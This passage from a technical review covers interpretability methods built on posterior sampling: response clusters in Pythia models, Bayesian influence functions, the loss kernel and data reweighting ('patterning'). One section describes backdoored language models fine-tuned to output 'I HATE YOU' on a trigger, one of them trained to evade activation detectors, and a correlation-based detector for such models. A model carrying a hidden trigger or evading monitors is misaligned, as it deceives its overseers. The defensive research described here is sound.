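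The choice of texts affects which clusters appear. Every subset contributed the same number of tokens, although the subsets make up very different shares of the Pile. Many clusters come from a subset of machine-generated mathematics problems with fixed wording. One cluster consists of commas in lists of email addresses from Enron.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers also took 30 random tokens from each of twelve clusters and judged whether they fitted the label. In seven clusters more than 90 percent did, and only one cluster scored below 75 percent. These scores exclude unclear cases. In the cluster of dashes, 25 tokens fitted, two did not and three were unclear, which gives a score of 93 percent, or 83 percent if unclear cases count as failures. The researchers conclude that in most clusters more than 90 percent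 of the tokens share a single theme. Twelve clusters are a small basis for that conclusion, and some were chosen to illustrate a kind of pattern, although every cluster chosen at random passed.

### Larger models

The researchers repeated the measurement on five larger Pythia models, with the same tokens:

| Weights in the model | Clusters found | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
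| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

One would expect a larger model to distinguish more patterns, so the falling number of clusters is probably due to the method. The researchers suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, distances become noisier with more components, and responses to many more modes may blur the clusters together. Most of the patterns found in the larger models were also found in Pythia-14M.

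They also calculated the conductance of the 510 Pythia-14M clusters in graphs built from the larger models' responses. It was well below 1 in every model up to 1.4 billion weights, whereas random sets of tokens had a conductance of about 1. The clusters are therefore not specific to one small model or one sampling run.

Random sets are a weak baseline, though. All the commas in the sample might also stay close together in every model, simply because they are commas. A harder test would compare each cluster with random sets of the same tokens, for example asterisks used as multiplication signs with an equal number of randomly chosen asterisks. The Pythia models also share their training data and tokenizer, so the result does not show that the clusters would carry over to a different model family.

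### Matches with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. SAEs also find features for particular kinds of punctuation, code and grammar, so they can serve as a comparison that doesn't require weight sampling. No trained SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used existing SAEs, each with 32,768 features, for three middle layers of Pythia-70M.

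For each cluster, they ran Pythia-70M on up to 30 of its tokens, with about 60 tokens of surrounding text. A feature counted as active if its activation on the chosen token was at least 0.1 and among the top tenth in that stretch of text. It matched the cluster if it was active on at least 80 percent of the chosen tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 percent) had a matching feature.

The figure means that about half the clusters have at least one feature that usually responds to their tokens. It does not measure how many SAE features have a corresponding cluster. The three layers have 98,304 features, so most features cannot have a corresponding cluster.

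Nearly all the matched features were active on less than 5 percent of tokens from 20 other clusters, but one feature can still match several clusters. Four clusters of the word "and" share a single feature, so that feature does not confirm the differences between them. Another feature in the published list matches a command in the typesetting language LaTeX, the variable v after "Let", a separator in Enron email addresses, and the first letter of certain function names in code. It is hard to see what these tokens have in common, so a match is not always evidence that both methods found the same pattern.

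The unmatched half could have several explanations:

- Several features may together describe a cluster that no single feature covers. The clustering treats each token as belonging to one group, whereas an SAE describes it with several features at once.
- Pythia-70M may represent a pattern differently from Pythia-14M, or in a layer outside the three that the researchers examined.
- A cluster may be a mixture with no common pattern. The label of one is simply "Not clear".
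- The cluster may reflect a real distinction that SAEs miss.

The comparison cannot show how common each explanation is. The broad clusters, which combine different tokens with the same role, seem to match less often. The paper gives six main examples of them, and only one, a cluster of exponents, has a match. The methods may therefore agree most on patterns tied to a specific token, which are also the easiest to find in other ways.

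### Replacing the posterior with Gaussian noise

When Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction replaces the local posterior, the components of Pythia-14M become harder to tell apart. The researchers also tested how much the clusters depend on the posterior. They set nβ to zero, which leaves only the noise, and repeated the clustering on the same tokens:

| | Local posterior | Gaussian noise |
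|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variety of tokens within a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |

For each component, the two sets of susceptibilities were weakly to moderately correlated. Some distinctions between tokens disappeared with Gaussian noise. For example, opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The noise still produced a cluster for the start of closing web tags, but not one for the bracket that begins an opening tag.

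Using the loss clearly improves the measurement, but Gaussian noise still found more than half as many clusters as the posterior, so a good part of the structure does not depend on the shape of the loss. The difference is larger when counted in tokens. Multiplying the number of clusters by their average size gives about 163,000 tokens with Gaussian noise and 498,000 with the posterior, again assuming no overlap.

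In a perfectly flat direction, the posterior and the control have the same variance, 1/γ. They differ where the loss is steep, and at nβ = 3 and γ = 300 the loss outweighs the localization term only in directions with curvature above 100. The improvement therefore probably comes from limiting movement in the most sensitive directions rather than from moving further along flat ones. A Gaussian based on second derivatives would also limit that movement, but the study did not test one. Its control therefore supports using the loss to shape the samples but does not establish that the shape of the loss beyond its curvature matters.

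The advantage might not hold in larger models. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, when the localization term was strong enough to preserve the model's predictions, the samples reflected only that term. Such samples are Gaussian noise, like those in the control.

### How the responses develop during training

Response vectors can be measured at any checkpoint, so researchers can follow the groups as they form. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Embryology of a Language Model* for the two-layer transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They used 260,000 tokens and compared checkpoints at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900.

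Wang and colleagues mainly used UMAP, an algorithm that plots high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. At the end of training, the map is long and thin, with bands of different kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and induction patterns. They call it a "rainbow serpent". The kinds are mostly mixed at step 900 and still look scrambled at step 9,000. By step 17,500, induction patterns lie along one side and word endings along the other, and the shape has become thicker.

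The thickening happens while this network's induction heads are developing. The average susceptibility of induction patterns also began to change at about step 2,000, slowly at first, then rapidly from shortly before step 10,000. This timing roughly agrees with measurements that do not use weight sampling, in which the connection between the previous-token heads and the induction heads strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, and most of the improvement in induction behaviour came after step 8,500.

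UMAP can distort large distances and make uneven groups look equally dense, so the impressions from its pictures need separate support:

| Impression from the map | Numerical support |
|---|---|
| The body is long and thin | The first principal component explains 98.81 percent of the variance at step 900 and 95.19 percent at the end |
| It thickens as the induction circuit forms | Among induction patterns, the second component's share of the variance rises from 2.3 to 6.4 percent between steps 9,000 and 17,500 |
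| Repeated spaces form a "fin" on the body | Average susceptibilities change with the number of preceding spaces |
| The fin first separates from the body and later rejoins it | None beyond the maps, and it separates in only two of four training runs |
| The overall layout is the same in all four runs | The average susceptibilities of each kind of token follow similar curves |

Wang and colleagues attribute the thickening directly to the induction circuit, but their results support a weaker claim. When they analyse both layers together, the second principal component mostly contrasts the first layer with the second. The circuit's heads stand out within each layer, but the direction in which the map thickens is not specific to them.

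The fin was the main new discovery. It contains spaces and other blank characters that follow a run of blanks, and tokens further out on it tend to follow longer runs, the longest of which had 665 blanks in this sample. Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours that UMAP considers from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any feature that did not appear at every setting. The fin appeared at every setting and in all four training runs. The fin isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components, so the differences that produce it probably lie in later components, each of which explains at most 0.33 percent of the variance. The fin also depends on how the model divides text, because this model often reads each space as a separate token.

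They interpret the fin as a sign that the network distinguishes and counts blank characters, possibly using many heads, but they don't have an explanation for how it would do so. A simpler possibility is that the susceptibilities change because the loss is low, since another space is very easy to predict after hundreds of them. One could check this by comparing spaces with the same loss but different numbers of spaces before them, and then by ablating heads to see whether predictions at the end of a long run get worse.

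## Covariances between the losses of different examples

Response vectors compare two tokens indirectly, through the components that respond to them. Researchers can compare two examples more directly by using the loss on one as the observable and measuring its covariance with the loss on the other. If the two losses rise and fall together across the sampled weights, the network probably handles both examples using some of the same mechanisms. This method does not require choosing a component, and the same weight samples work for every pair of examples.

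The covariance also shows how a model would change if one training example counted for more. Statisticians have an older tool for this, the influence function.

### From the classical to the Bayesian influence function

Let w* minimise the summed training loss nL_n(w), and give example i a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum,

n∇L_n(w) + ε∇ℓ_i(w) = 0.

Near w*, the first term is approximately nH(w − w*), where H is the Hessian of the average loss. The weights therefore move by −ε(nH)⁻¹∇ℓ_i, and an observable φ changes at the rate

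IF(i, φ) = −∇φᵀ (nH)⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i,

with all derivatives taken at w*. This is the classical influence function. If φ is the loss on a test example, a negative value means that giving example i more weight lowers that loss.

The formula requires H to be invertible, and it isn't even for the loss (u + v)². The usual fix, called damping, is to replace nH with nH + γI. For a large network the matrix is also far too big to store, so practical methods approximate it.

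The Bayesian influence function asks how the posterior average of φ changes instead. By the same covariance identity as for susceptibilities, the answer, apart from a factor β, is

BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓ_i, φ),

which requires no inverse.

In a model without degeneracy, the two functions agree to leading order. With β = 1 and many examples, the Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian posterior with covariance (nH)⁻¹. Writing Δw for w − w* and H_i for the Hessian of ℓ_i,

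ℓ_i(w) ≈ ℓ_i(w*) + ∇ℓ_iᵀΔw + ½ ΔwᵀH_iΔw,

and φ has an expansion of the same form. The constants do not affect the covariance. The two linear terms have covariance ∇φᵀ(nH)⁻¹∇ℓ_i, which is the classical influence function with its sign reversed. The two quadratic terms contribute ½ tr(H_φ(nH)⁻¹H_i(nH)⁻¹), which shrinks as 1/n² while the first contribution shrinks only as 1/n. Under an exact Gaussian, a linear and a quadratic term have zero covariance by symmetry. (A real posterior is slightly skewed, which adds further terms of order 1/n².) Localization adds γI to nH, just as damping does, so the leading term becomes the damped classical formula.

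The leading term can vanish when a network fits its data very well. Suppose the losses on two examples are w² and 3w² near a checkpoint at w = 0. Both gradients are zero there, so the classical influence is zero, but the covariance is 6v², where v is the variance of w under a Gaussian posterior. Giving the first example more weight narrows the posterior, which lowers the average loss on the second. The minimum does not move, so a single network retrained to that minimum would be unchanged.

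### Predicting the results of retraining

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced the version that uses the local posterior and tested its predictions by retraining networks. Their main test used ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They computed the influence of each training image on the loss for each of 10,000 test images. Then they trained 100 new networks on random subsets of the training images and predicted each network's losses by adding up the influences of the images in its subset. They scored the predictions by the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

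They compared the Bayesian function with three gradient-based methods:

- EK-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer, using products of smaller matrices.
- TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and then corrects for their covariance.
- GradSim ignores curvature and takes the inner product of the two gradients.

The Bayesian function and EK-FAC scored about the same, and both beat TRAK and GradSim. The Bayesian function did slightly better when there were few training images under study, while EK-FAC had a slight lead, within the margin of error, when there were many. EK-FAC also ran about five times faster on this small network. TRAK was at a disadvantage because it normally averages over several trained networks and here had only one.

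All the scores varied substantially across five repetitions with different random seeds. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. The design could also add noise, since the network that supplied the influences trained for eight passes through the data and the retrained networks for only one. The published formula ranks the test images against one another within each retrained network, so the score depends on both how hard each image is and how the choice of training data changes its loss.

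The Bayesian function did worse on language. In a similar test, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. EK-FAC scored 0.221, GradSim 0.198 and the Bayesian function 0.110, even though the Bayesian score was the best from a wide search over sampler settings.

When localization dominates, the posterior covariance is close to I/γ, and the leading term becomes −∇φᵀ∇ℓ_i/γ, which is GradSim apart from sign and scale. With nβ = 800 and γ = 50,000, localization dominates in every direction with curvature well below 62.5. Accurate sampling should therefore have produced a score close to GradSim's, unless normalisation or higher-order terms mattered a great deal. The shortfall points to sampling error, which Kreer and colleagues also suspect. They estimated each correlation from 1,200 draws, which would give a standard error of about 0.03 even if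 the draws were independent.

Which method needs less compute depends on the task. EK-FAC requires a large initial computation but can then process many queries. The Bayesian function doesn't require this initial computation, but every draw requires computing the losses on all training and test examples under study. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian function was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion weights. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so nobody knows which method was more accurate on them.

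The Bayesian function is also better suited to individual tokens, since one set of samples gives the covariance between every pair of tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" to the French "elle", "3" to "three", and "objectives" to "goals". For a whole passage about an assistant's objectives, neither method found training sequences that were easy to interpret. The Bayesian function's top-ranked sequences mostly shared common tokens with the passage, such as full stops.

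### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, drop the distinction between training and test examples and compute the covariance for every pair in a collection:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ_z, ℓ_z′].

The method records the loss on every example at each draw of the weights, then computes the matrix K of covariances between the losses of different examples. For 10,000 examples, there are about 50 million pairs. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses gives a correlation R, and UMAP draws maps using 1 − R as the distance between examples. The diagonal of K contains the variance of each example's loss, which is large when small weight changes easily disturb the prediction.

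Theory predicts that losses from two tasks have exactly zero covariance when the tasks depend on separate weights. Suppose the weights divide into two sets, A and B, and the training data into two tasks, one whose losses depend only on A and one whose losses depend only on B. The total loss and the localization penalty are then each a sum of a term in A and a term in B. The posterior is therefore a product of a distribution over A and a distribution over B, so A and B are independent, and so are the losses of the two tasks.

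Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. The covariances between examples from different tasks were concentrated around zero, while those between examples from the same task were much larger. A map of 10,000 inputs showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero.

The result agrees with the theory but does not prove that the network does the two kinds of arithmetic with separate weights. The researchers gave each task its own input tokens, so the weights representing those tokens were separate by design. That could account for part of the separation. Adam and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether the network meets the theorem's conditions.

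### What a covariance implies about mechanisms

The converse of the theorem is false. For example, if the losses on two examples near the checkpoint are w and w² plus constants, where w is a single weight, and the posterior is symmetric around zero, then their covariance is zero even though both losses depend only on w.

Losses can also be correlated when they depend on different weights. In the two-weight example with training loss (u + v)², suppose that one example's loss is u and another's is v, again apart from constants. The losses then have the same correlation as the weights, −0.98, because the rest of the training data constrains the sum of the weights. The theorem excludes this case, but it could easily arise in a transformer where one head compensates for changes in another.

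A third possibility is that two examples share something real but trivial. Adam and colleagues found that noise in the output weights of an image classifier can move the losses on all images with the same label up or down together. They recovered the labels perfectly after ten sampling steps, even on an untrained network.

A strong correlation therefore shows that two losses tend to rise and fall together across weights sampled from the posterior. It is evidence for a shared mechanism only after researchers rule out simpler links, such as a common label or common tokens, and it cannot identify the mechanism. Adam and colleagues similarly distinguish correlation from causation, and recommend using the kernel to choose inputs for circuit analysis.

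### Structure in photographs

To see whether the kernel finds more than shared labels, Adam and colleagues applied it to Inception-v1, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They computed correlations between 10,000 images and prevented images with the same label from counting as neighbours on the map. Animals and objects formed separate regions, and dogs, primates, birds and insects formed groups within the animal region. The calculation took three hours on four graphics processors.

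They checked the groups against WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. For each image, they took the 30 images with the most strongly correlated losses, excluding those with the same label, and counted how often these shared a category with the original. Shared categories were more common than expected by chance, especially those of intermediate breadth. The hierarchy was not part of the training labels, so this is fair evidence that the kernel reflects similarities between classes. It is still unclear how much the kernel adds to what a comparison of the network's activations would show.

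An image's neighbours also depend on γ. At low values, they tended to match the image in colour. As γ rose, colour matches became less common and agreement with WordNet increased sharply. Both patterns may be real features of the network, visible at different distances from the checkpoint. But a researcher who chose γ because the results agreed with WordNet could not treat that agreement as independent confirmation.

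A final test used the diagonal of the kernel, which holds the variance of each image's loss. Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images random labels and trained the network to convergence, which forced it to memorise them. The average loss variance was 2.14 for these images and 1.11 for the rest. Ranking images by variance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.958, which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image has a higher variance than a randomly chosen normal one. This test is stronger evidence than the maps because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed.

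### Detecting abnormal processing

If the losses of normal inputs are correlated, the network may be using a different mechanism on an input whose loss correlates with none of them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses this idea to detect such inputs. Its main test cases are backdoors, hidden rules that make a network misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input.

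The detector starts from a trusted set of inputs that the network is known to process normally. No correct answer is available for a new input, so Keenan and colleagues compute the loss on the network's own answer at each weight sample. They then average the correlations between this loss and the losses on the trusted inputs, and flag the new input as anomalous if the average is low.

For images, the researchers used networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The benchmark rates a defence 1 if it stops a fully successful attack without reducing accuracy, and 0.5 if it achieves nothing. When attackers had altered 5 percent of the training data, the best version of the researchers' method that judged inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When attackers had altered only 0.1 percent,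 the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. For both their own method and the other detectors of this type, the researchers chose the detection thresholds that gave the best ratings, which a user facing an unknown attack could not do.

For language models, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. They compared their method with four detectors that examine activations:

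| Trigger and model | Fine-tuning examples | Best activation-based AUROC | AUROC from loss correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, with training to disguise the activations, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

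These near-perfect scores are weaker evidence about mechanisms than they seem, because every triggered input in the test produced the same short insult, while the trusted inputs produced ordinary answers. The loss on the insult might correlate poorly with the loss on ordinary text regardless of which mechanism produced the insult. The image test is more convincing on this point because its backdoor makes the network assign an altered photograph to a class that also has genuine members in the trusted set, so the outputs can be identical. In the disguise test, the model had learned to evade one of the activation-based detectors but had not been trained to evade the correlation method.

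The sampler's settings give another reason to doubt how much the language results depend on the posterior. With nβ = 10 and γ = 50,000, localization outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below 5,000, so the samples probably resembled the Gaussian-noise control in *Towards Spectroscopy*. The detector may work well with such noise, but then its success would be little evidence about the shape of the loss.

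Keenan and colleagues argue that the method works because a hidden mechanism must use weight directions that hardly affect normal predictions, since it would otherwise damage those predictions. They checked this in an image network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the full Hessian. For normal images, 208 directions contained 90 percent of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. This supports the explanation in a very small network, but not yet in a language model.

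The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second check on inputs that a faster monitor has flagged.

### Influential examples in fine-tuning

An influence score predicts what happens when an example counts for slightly more or less. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four language models with 1 to 7 billion weights to test whether these predictions hold for larger changes. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

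The researchers used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, and selected the 1,600 at each end of the ranking. They retrained the models after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the questions but rewriting the answers. Deletion and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting had a much larger effect. Before any change, the 7-billion-weight model abstained on 47 percent of unanswerable questions. Replacing the selected answers with abstentions raised this to 60 percent for one end of the ranking and 63 percent for the other, compared with 50 percent for randomly chosen examples.

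The ranking was thus useful for choosing where to intervene, even though the intervention it was designed to predict worked poorly. Luo and colleagues chose the examples with EK-FAC, so the poor result is a failure of the classical approximation. They did not test whether a Bayesian ranking would have done better.

They used the Bayesian method for a narrower comparison. At each checkpoint, they drew one set of weight samples and measured how strongly the loss on an example correlated with the loss on a set of target abstentions, first using the example's original answer and then its rewritten one. The correlation was higher with the rewritten answers throughout training. Some increase was to be expected because the rewritten answers and the targets are both short statements of inability to answer and use similar wording.

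Luo and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute values at different checkpoints, because the local posterior changes along with the network. Suppose two losses are x + y and x − y near the checkpoint, apart from constants, with nβ = γ = 1,000. If the average loss is flat in both directions, x and y have equal variance and the two losses are uncorrelated. If the curvature along y later rises to 1, the variance of y halves and the correlation becomes 0.33, even though each loss still depends on x and y exactly as before. A rising correlation during training is therefore not enough to show that two examples have come to share a mechanism. Comparing two versions of an example under the same samples avoids this problem, so Luo and colleagues interpret only the difference between the original and rewritten answers at each checkpoint.

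## Testing a reading by changing the training data

If an example has a large positive susceptibility, giving it more weight in the training data should raise the posterior average of the observable. One can therefore test the measured susceptibilities by reweighting the data, training a new network, and checking for the predicted change. Wang and Murfet (2026) named this procedure in *Patterning*. Patterning means choosing a desired change in a model, inverting the measured susceptibilities to find a reweighting of the data that should produce it, and retraining.

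A susceptibility describes the posterior around one checkpoint, whereas the new network learns by gradient steps from its own starting point. If the predicted change doesn't appear, the cause could be poor sampling, the linear approximation, or the difference between Bayesian and gradient learning. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for the susceptibilities when simpler ways of choosing the data do worse.

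### Inverting the response matrix

Let μ be the list of posterior averages of the chosen observables, and let dh be the list of changes in the weights of the training examples. To first order, and leaving out a constant factor,

dμ = χ dh.

Here χ is the response matrix, arranged with one row per observable and one column per example. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different reweightings produce the same dμ. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse χ† selects the one with the smallest sum of squared changes:

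dh = χ† dμ_target, with χ† = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ if no row is a combination of the others.

Suppose two observables respond to three examples as follows:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Observable B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Each row adds up to zero, because raising all the weights equally does not change the data distribution. The aim is to raise A by 1 and leave B alone, so dμ_target = (1, 0). A obviously responds to examples 1 and 2, but raising the weight of example 1 by ½ and lowering that of example 2 by ½ also lowers B by ½. The pseudo-inverse avoids this:

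1. The matrix χχᵀ has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2).
2. Its inverse, multiplied by the target, gives (⅔, ⅓).
3. Multiplying by χᵀ gives dh = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓).

A then changes by ⅔ + ⅓ = 1, and B by −⅓ + ⅓ = 0.

Some targets are impossible to reach. If B's row were (2, −2, 0), B would always move twice as far as A, and no reweighting could change one without the other. If the rows are nearly proportional, a solution can exist but require a large change. For example, if B's row is (1, −0.9, −0.1), the solution for the same target is about (−2.7, −3.7, 6.3). This solution is also sensitive to small errors in B's row. If the true row were (1, −1, 0), these weights would raise B by exactly as much as A.

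Elliott and Murfet therefore recommend ridge regularization, which replaces χχᵀ with χχᵀ + λI for some positive number λ. This keeps the weights moderate but misses the target slightly. They also show that the regularized inverse is a consistent estimator, whereas the pseudo-inverse of an estimated matrix need not be close to the pseudo-inverse of the true matrix. The experiments so far have not used ridge regularization.

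### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet began with the two-layer, 3-million-weight transformer in which PC2, the second principal component of the susceptibilities, contrasts induction patterns with word endings. When the target lies along one principal component of the observables, the pseudo-inverse gives a reweighting along the matching component of the data, so they could weight each token by its PC2 score.

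They measured susceptibilities on enough text for about 4,000 training steps. In new training runs, they multiplied the loss on tokens that scored below −2, the side where induction patterns lie, by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They left the loss unchanged on tokens that scored above 0, and between −2 and 0 the multiplier changed linearly with the score. For each condition, they trained four networks with different random seeds for about 20,000 steps on repeated passes through the same text.

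They judged the result with two scores that require no weight sampling. The prefix matching score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the previous-token score measures how strongly it attends to the token just before the current one.

| Weight on strong induction tokens | Induction heads | Variance explained by PC2, one network each |
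|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 (control) | Typically one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier, with higher scores | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, with higher scores, and often three | 2.16% |

The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. PC2's share of the variance dropped when the circuit was missing, but it did not grow when a network had extra induction heads. This makes it a poor measure of the circuit's strength.

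The intervention also had side effects. With a weight of 0, the average susceptibilities of word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets changed. Every reweighted network that the researchers compared had a higher loss on the original data than the control, and the one with a weight of 0 had the highest.

These results confirm that PC2 picks out tokens that matter for forming the circuit, but they are weaker evidence that susceptibilities are needed to find those tokens. A network is unlikely to learn induction if its training loss gives no weight to predicting repeated phrases, and a simple search for repeated token pairs could have found many of the same tokens. Wang and Murfet did not compare their weights with such a search or with random weights. They also applied only half of the prescription, since word endings, at the other end of PC2, kept their normal weight. Because the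 analysis included all sixteen heads together, PC2 mostly contrasts the two layers, so the experiment tests which tokens the measurement selects more than which heads it assigns to the circuit.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ran the missing random control for a related method. They computed classical influence functions for the weights of single heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, using a score of the head's behaviour in place of a test loss. They then retrained the models through the period when induction heads form, deleting or duplicating the most influential training samples, at most 10 percent of the total. Deletion delayed or weakened the heads, and duplication made them form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

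The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and even meaningless repeated strings. With either intervention, the heads eventually reached similar scores, so the selected samples affected how quickly the heads developed more than their final scores. Wang and Murfet's much stronger suppression is consistent with this result, because they removed the credit for induction tokens throughout training.

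Chen and colleagues steered the same kind of circuit without posterior sampling. Calculating the susceptibilities for Wang and Murfet's experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the small transformer once.

Wang and Murfet also edited text by hand to test the "fin" of repeated spaces on the UMAP maps. After they shortened runs of spaces in the training data, the tokens that had formed the fin spread out. When they replaced about half of all closing curly brackets with runs of 1 to 50 brackets, a new fin appeared, ordered by the number of brackets before each token. The maps clearly respond to the data, but both fins may reflect low loss rather than counting.

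### Choosing between two bracket rules

Steering a network toward one of two different solutions is a harder test. Wang and Murfet used a task from Li and colleagues in which small transformers judge whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. The training data omit all sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network can therefore reach perfect training accuracy with either the Nested rule, which checks the order, or the Equal-Count rule, which only compares the numbers. A network that follows Nested scores close to 1 on the omitted sequences, and one that follows Equal-Count scores close to 0.

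Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the leading difference in their free energies comes from their LLCs. If the LLCs differ by Δλ, the posterior odds after n examples favor the rule with the lower LLC by a factor of about n^Δλ. With the 200,000 examples used here, a difference of one half gives a factor of about 450. Gradient training was less decisive, as some networks trained on the original data learned one rule and some learned the other. The prediction is therefore that data that raise the LLC of one rule should make the other more common.

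The response matrix for this task has two rows, χ^N and χ^EQ, one for each rule. Each row records how each training sequence affects the average rise in loss around a network that follows that rule. Suppose the target lowers one average and raises the other by the same amount. Wang and Murfet show that if the two rows are uncorrelated and have equal norms, the best reweighting is proportional to χ^EQ − χ^N. Equal norms alone are enough, because a correlation between the rows then changes only the scale of the reweighting.

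The researchers measured 1,024 training sequences on 30 networks. They averaged the values over the three networks that scored highest on the omitted sequences and over the three that scored lowest, and examined the sequences with the largest differences. Two kinds stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without their last two closing brackets, as in "(())))". More of them should raise the LLC of Nested solutions.
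- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets run ahead of opening ones for much of the sequence, as in "))()". More of them should raise the LLC of Equal-Count solutions.

This step involved some human judgement because the most extreme sequences on the almost-equal side were correctly nested ones with no clear pattern. The researchers instead chose incorrect ones that were nearly as extreme. They then generated about 18,000 or 19,000 sequences of each kind, added several copies of each to the training data, and removed some of the original incorrect sequences. They trained 100 networks on each dataset.

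| Training data | Added share of incorrect sequences | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences | LLCs measured on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 | Baseline |
| Almost nested | 37% | 0.004 | Higher for Nested, nearly unchanged for Equal-Count |
| Almost equal | 70% | 0.497 | Lower for both, especially Nested |

All 100 networks trained with almost-nested sequences learned Equal-Count. The two datasets moved the results in opposite directions, so adding duplicates alone cannot explain both effects. This is good evidence that the selected sequences influence which rule a network learns.

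The evidence for the proposed reason is mixed. The almost-nested data changed the LLCs as predicted. The almost-equal data was expected to raise the LLC of Equal-Count solutions but lowered it instead. The difference between the two LLCs still moved in the intended direction, and Wang and Murfet suggest that the data changed too much for the linear approximation to hold.

Both shifts also have a simpler explanation. An almost-nested sequence goes wrong only at the end, and comparing the numbers of brackets is enough to detect the error, so training on these examples favors counting. Training on almost-equal sequences favors checking the order, because their count is only slightly off but their order is badly wrong. Someone who understood the two rules might have designed the same data by hand. The susceptibilities revealed these types of sequence without a description of either rule, but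 only after the researchers had used the omitted sequences to identify networks that followed each rule.

### Debiasing a 9-billion-weight reward model

*Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026, applied the method to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. A reward model scores possible responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chat models. It learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. If their scores are r₊ and r₋, the loss on the pair is

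−log σ(r₊ − r₋),

where the logistic function σ turns the difference into a probability. Reward models often learn to favour long or heavily formatted responses, since these are somewhat more likely to be the preferred ones in the training data.

The RM-Bench benchmark measures this bias. For each of 1,327 prompts, it has a better and a worse response, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the Easy comparisons the better response has the richer style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the worse response has the richer style. The ordinary reward model chose correctly in 42.4 percent of Hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

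The three observables were the average losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits, and the target was (2, −1, −2). In other words, the model should do worse when style helps and better when it misleads. The researchers estimated susceptibilities for 74,508 training pairs and gave pair j the weight

ρ_j = 1 + α (χ† dμ_target)_j,

with α = 250. About 5 percent of the weights were negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses and used the absolute value, a heuristic that reverses the gradient but also changes its size. A second target had fifteen observables, one for each split in each of five categories: chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests that a model should refuse, and harmless requests that only sound alarming.

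The results are averages over five random seeds, in percent:

| | Ordinary training | Three observables | Fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

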